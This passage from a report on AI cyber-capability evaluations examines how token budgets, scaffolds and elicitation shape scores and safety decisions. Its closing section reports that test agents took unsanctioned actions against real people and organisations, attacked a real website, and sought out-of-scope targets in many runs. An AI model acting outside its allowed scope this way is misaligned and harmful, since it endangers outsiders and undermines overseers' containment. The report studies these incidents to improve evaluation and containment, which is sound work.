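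Irregular warns that its measure suits some attackers better than others. A criminal who tries thousands of poorly defended targets can ignore failed attempts. When a group attacks one well-monitored target, a failure may alert the defenders and close off the route, so the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts matters more than the price.

### Models that stopped improving before 1 million tokens

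In the international joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues found that both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Model F solved more than half of the InterCode-CTF puzzles with 125,000 tokens. On Cybench, model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of failed attempts, but doubling its limit barely helped.

One likely reason is that E and F, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, were less capable than the newest models in the later study. The older models that UK AISI and Irregular tested also gained less from large budgets, and E's repetition would waste tokens under any limit.

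Age alone may not explain the difference, because o3, released in April 2025, was still improving slightly at 50 million tokens on UK AISI's tasks, where its scaffold used compaction. An agent that handles a long history poorly can repeat work, as the *Cybench* agent did when it lost its notes and kept rereading the same files. Running E and F with and without compaction, on the same puzzles and with the same large budget, would show how much compaction mattered.

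The choice of tasks could also produce a plateau. Once an agent has solved the puzzles within its reach, its score stays flat until the budget is large enough for the next hardest ones, which may need far more than 5 million tokens or be beyond the model's ability at any budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. The newest models may therefore plateau too, at a budget larger than most tests allow.

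### Task length and tokens

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the report behind the mid-2026 news coverage of benchmarks that underestimate agents, links the tokens a task requires to the time a skilled person would need for it. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the researchers took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to succeed. The relation was roughly a power law:

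tokens = c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long requires ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7.

The institute's rule of thumb is also that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. These figures rise faster than the formula allows, since under it an hour-long task would need at most about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. They are best read as very rough magnitudes.

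The number of tokens needed per hour of human work also varies widely. No model that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take a person about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. But in May 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved the institute's six longest CTF tasks in every attempt with at most 2.5 million tokens each. Each task would take an expert at least eight hours. The institute accepts that the token requirement may fall as models improve.

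In software engineering, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a much weaker correlation between experts' estimates of task length and agents' token use on SWE-bench Verified. It was 0.32, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Some tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. UK AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, which leaves out much of the waste in a typical run and probably makes the link look stronger.

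If longer tasks do require more tokens, a fixed token limit cuts them off first. This affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which UK AISI defines here as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. As of May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

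The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the larger budget.

### Where a larger budget helps

UK AISI concludes that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work and recover from mistakes. For example, an agent can run its code or try an exploit, see that it failed and change its approach. By contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that models answered without tools.

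How much a larger budget helps depends on more than whether agents can check their work. Agents can run code on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks, yet raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Typical tests of that benchmark already use large budgets, and agents may have made most of their gains before reaching 16 million tokens. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

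McFadyen and colleagues also varied the feedback agents received. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, further submissions added 9.3 points when models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct. Feedback did not significantly change success on TerminalBench, perhaps because agents could already test much of their work.

Larger budgets gave mixed results in defensive security work. Kassianik and colleagues asked agents to investigate recorded attacks by searching a company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They observed that agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. GPT-5.5, however, scored 6.9 points higher with a limit of $2.10 than with $0.80.

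## What elicitation gaps mean for designing and reading evaluations

A failed hacking test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent might have succeeded with more tokens, a better tool or a clearer prompt. Developers and governments still rely on failures when they decide whether a model is safe to release. How much they can rely on a failure depends on the quality of the test setup and on which attackers they are worried about.

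### Measured scores as lower bounds

A model's ability on a group of tasks can be defined as its score in the best setup that anyone could build:

ability = max score(s), over all possible setups s

Evaluators try only a few setups, so the score they report is a lower bound on the model's ability, apart from chance.

This reasoning holds only if the successes are genuine. Naptime's scores fell after the researchers removed an unintended easy solution, and memorised flags also inflate scores. A test may also be easier than the attack it represents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against Firefox's JavaScript engine. The test supplied known crashes as starting points and left out the browser's process sandbox, so the model might do much worse against a complete browser.

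More attempts with one setup reduce the uncertainty about its success rate, but not about the success rates of other setups. If an agent fails all n independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 26% for ten attempts and 3% for 100. A hundred failures at 2 million tokens per attempt make a success rate well above 3% unlikely at that budget, but the rate at 50 million tokens could still be 30%.

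A failure is most useful for a safety decision when the agent had everything the relevant attackers could plausibly have and neither a larger budget nor a different scaffold changed the result. Evaluators also need to read the records to check that the failures were real in METR's sense. If the score is far below the level that would cause concern, a moderate elicitation gap doesn't matter. Even then, the conclusion is temporary because someone may later build a better setup.

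Developers can also act before they know the full extent of a model's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided in early August that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the company's Critical threshold. Acting on an inconclusive result in this way risks delaying a model that turns out to be less dangerous.

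### A worked example with a 20% threshold

In UK AISI's illustration, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 20% of the tasks. If each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points, the model crosses that threshold at about 14 million tokens, seven times the original budget.

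The developer could try to correct for a small budget by lowering the threshold. The last column of this table subtracts the points that a model would still gain by 50 million tokens:

| Token budget in the test | This model's score | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | −5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 14 million | 20% | 10% |
| 50 million | 30% | 20% |

At 2 million tokens, the adjusted threshold is below zero, so even a model that solved nothing would fail. At 10 million tokens, a model could pass by scoring below 7.5%, but this model scored far higher.

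In practice, an evaluator would not know in advance how much each doubling of the token budget adds, because the gain differs between models and a model that scores zero might gain nothing from more tokens. The evaluator would have to run at least some tasks with a large budget to estimate the gain. UK AISI suggests developing ways to extrapolate from shorter runs, and argues that decision-makers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets".

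### Searching for the ceiling

Evaluators who elicit as strongly as possible want to know what the model could do in the best setup they can find. The case for this is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because outsiders then have years to improve on the developer's tools and prompts. The developer also cannot withdraw the model if outsiders discover something alarming.

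However, evaluators may not know when they have reached the ceiling, since some models were still improving at UK AISI's highest budget of 100 million tokens. Strong elicitation also takes skilled labour, which evaluators may divide unevenly. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. If a tuned model outperforms an untuned one, some of the lead may come from the engineers' work. The best result may also depend on a scaffold or budget that few attackers could match.

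### Holding the setup fixed

UK AISI keeps its scaffold simple and its token limit at 2.5 million so that a higher score reflects a better model. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out.

UK AISI says it also needs the limit to calculate a time horizon, because recent models solve too many of the tasks without it.

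Readers may mistake an evaluation result for the limit of the model's ability. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, but this estimate applies only to similar tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt under the token limit, and it solved the sixth in every attempt once UK AISI removed the limit. A fixed token limit can also distort the trend across models, since newer models gain more from additional tokens.

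### Matching a specified attacker

Evaluators can instead choose an attacker and give the agent the tools and money that this attacker would have. This tests whether the model would help that attacker do something they could not do otherwise, which is the question that matters most for many safeguards. A result that requires a million-dollar budget may be irrelevant to a lone criminal. A government could use far more than 2.5 million tokens, so a test with that limit is a poor guide to what it could do.

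The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, gives a specific attacker profile. It describes non-state attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code uses this profile to protect model weights, but evaluators could use a similar one for elicitation.

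If the group spent 1% of that money on model fees, it could afford roughly 1,000 runs at UK AISI's average cost of $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit. If each run had a 0.5% chance of success, an evaluator would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing a success in five runs, while the group would have about a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. This assumes that the runs are independent and that failures don't alert the defenders.

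This approach depends on a profile that may be wrong or soon out of date. Skilled attackers may help an agent when it gets stuck, which an automated test would miss. A new free tool can also give inexperienced attackers abilities that the evaluator assumed only experts had.

### How scaffolds changed scores on GAIA

Starace's GAIA study shows how the choice of a standard setup can affect a comparison between models. Each model attempted 139 questions three times in each of the three scaffolds. The baseline was a ReAct loop, like Palisade's agent. In the second, a planner divided the task, an actor used the tools and a rater reviewed the work. The third wrote a complete plan without using tools, then carried it out.

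On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 69% with the baseline and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%. With the planner, actor and rater, Gemini scored 75% and Opus scored 84%. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these scaffolds would therefore have disagreed about which model was better. The baseline also had different tools, but the change was the same for both models.

The reversal depends on excluding the runs that a software defect affected. If those runs count as failures, Gemini probably stays ahead in both scaffolds.

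The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of how each organised the work. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 75% with the planner, actor and rater and 86% with the scaffold that planned everything first. Each correct answer also cost less with the second scaffold, at $0.23 compared with $0.41. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance may account for much of the difference in scores. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, and the effects might differ with it on.

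Starace also cites Ndzomga's research on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, which found that models' rank order stayed stable even when their scores shifted. A fixed scaffold may therefore be enough for a broad ranking but unreliable for comparing two models with similar scores. Starace recommends testing at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the main result changes.

### When a specialised layer does part of the work

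When Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo, it relied on fixed control software and a library of working exploits, so the result measures the ability of the whole system. That is the relevant measure for a company defending a similar network, because a breach harms the company regardless of which component made it possible.

A developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to know what the model adds for someone who already has the layer:

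added ability = score(new model + layer) − score(best available alternative + layer)

The alternative could be an older model or a simple program without a language model. The ten planning models tested with Incalmo performed fairly similarly, so replacing one with another might add little on those networks, whereas the layer added much more. A success with the layer is therefore evidence of risk, but it doesn't show that the model can find or exploit a flaw by itself.

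The EU code's glossary includes "versions with access to different tools" among the versions of a model. Its recitals also ask developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. If a hacking layer is public and works with the model, it is hard to argue that developers could not foresee its use.

Publishing a layer can make many existing models more capable at once, including open-weight models that can't be withdrawn. Earlier safety tests may then be out of date even though the models haven't changed. People who could not have built the layer would gain the most. But publication also lets outside researchers check the results, helps defenders rehearse attacks and gives evaluators the same tools as attackers.

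Developers could publish the planning interface and keep the exploits private. This would limit what a weaker model could do, but it would offer less protection once models can write their own exploits, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the simulated Equifax network.

### Elicitation in the EU code

The code gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act and names cyber offence as one of four risks they must assess. Its evaluation rules call for "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Developers can reach this level by adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing power, or by training the model further for the test. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolds developers expect in normal use.

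These rules combine a search for the model's maximum capability with an attacker profile. They set no token budget or number of attempts, but require enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. Developers must also provide engineers to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score.

According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of this part of the code, developers must add a safety margin for possible under-elicitation. The code doesn't specify the margin's size. In the 20% example, a five-point margin would lead to the wrong answer at 2 million tokens and the right one at 10 million.

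The code lets developers skip some requirements if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. This comparison could miss a difference that appears only with a large token budget. Suppose two models both score 20% with 2 million tokens, but one gains 2 points each time the budget doubles and the other gains 5.4. With 50 million tokens, the first would score about 29% and the second about 45%. The code reduces this risk by also requiring that there be no known differences that could materially increase the danger, and by calling for a wide safety margin when information is incomplete.

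Developers have to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, what resources the evaluators had and how they scored the tests. They must also give it at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If more tools or computing power materially change what the model can do, they have to update the report. The public may see much less, because the code requires developers to publish only a summary with high-level descriptions, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

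### What developers disclose about their tests

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives many of the details needed to interpret its cyber tests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off to measure the underlying model. It did not report cyber scores for Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, because those safeguards pass flagged requests to an older model.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model had five runs per flaw in each of two conditions, with a limit of 300 turns per run. In one condition, a run ended if the model stopped early. In the other, the scaffold prompted it to continue, which raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of 16 possible steps. Across both conditions, the model achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs.

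Anthropic used the scaffold supplied by the benchmark's creators instead of one designed for its own model. This makes models easier to compare but may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic also warns that its results may not be comparable with public leaderboards because it turned off all safeguards.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and says the results reflect a special access programme and "not the default production configuration". The announcement's text gives no token limits or numbers of attempts, so readers cannot tell how much of Astra's apparent lead over Mythos 5.1 comes from the model. Starace calls comparisons of two models in different scaffolds "close to uninterpretable". OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data included material from the benchmark, so it built a test from 20 newer flaws. It also ran expert-led tests, in which Astra found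 previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The companies' thresholds describe abilities in words. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) identifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at that level. Under Anthropic's framework, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques. A Tier 2 model can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously", develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access.

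Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, partly because it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". That conclusion relies on the tests not finding such capability, so it is only as strong as the elicitation used in them. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was getting closer to Tier 2 and added safeguards against harmful cyber use despite the Tier 1 placement.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose about elicitation with the EU code's requirements. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests. UK AISI puts such details in its chart captions. For its easier CTF tasks, it averaged ten runs for older models and five for newer ones, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. For the harder tasks, it used five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Because the scores are averages,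 the extra runs for older models made their scores more precise without raising them, whereas a score @10 would have raised them.

UK AISI recommends that all evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Readers can then judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or a restrictive setup.

### Realistic access and containment

Evaluators often turn off safeguards and give agents internet access because real attackers may have unrestricted models and internet access too. In July 2026, this led to a serious incident at UK AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence that the actions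 caused real-world harm.

UK AISI had deliberately left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents sometimes acted outside the test even with correct instructions.

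OpenAI (2026) adds that UK AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack but had given no explicit rules for using the internet. OpenAI also describes a separate incident at Irregular, in which a configuration mistake gave internet access to tests that should have had none. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which a model then attacked. An evaluator can therefore expose outsiders to harm without choosing to give agents realistic access.

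Strong elicitation increases this exposure, because longer runs and more attempts give an agent more chances to act outside the test. In UK AISI's incident, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one unsanctioned action. The actual runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. Such reuse also makes scores harder to interpret, as it did in RAND's tests.

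Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but can hide abilities that depend on finding a tool or reading documentation. Evaluators can reduce this problem by providing local copies of common tools and documents, or by allowing connections only to approved sites. If an agent needs internet access only to download tools, as UK AISI intended, these measures may preserve most of the realism. They would work less well for testing whether an agent can gather information about a target online, and the result of a failed test under such restrictions would again be only a lower bound on the agent's ability.

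UK AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI planned to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards.

Better-behaved models may lower the risk. In OpenAI's tests with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access those targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But UK AISI argues that containment should not depend on a model staying within its limits. Evaluators don't know how a new model will behave, and the tests that reveal the most about its hacking ability also give it the most opportunity to cause harm.
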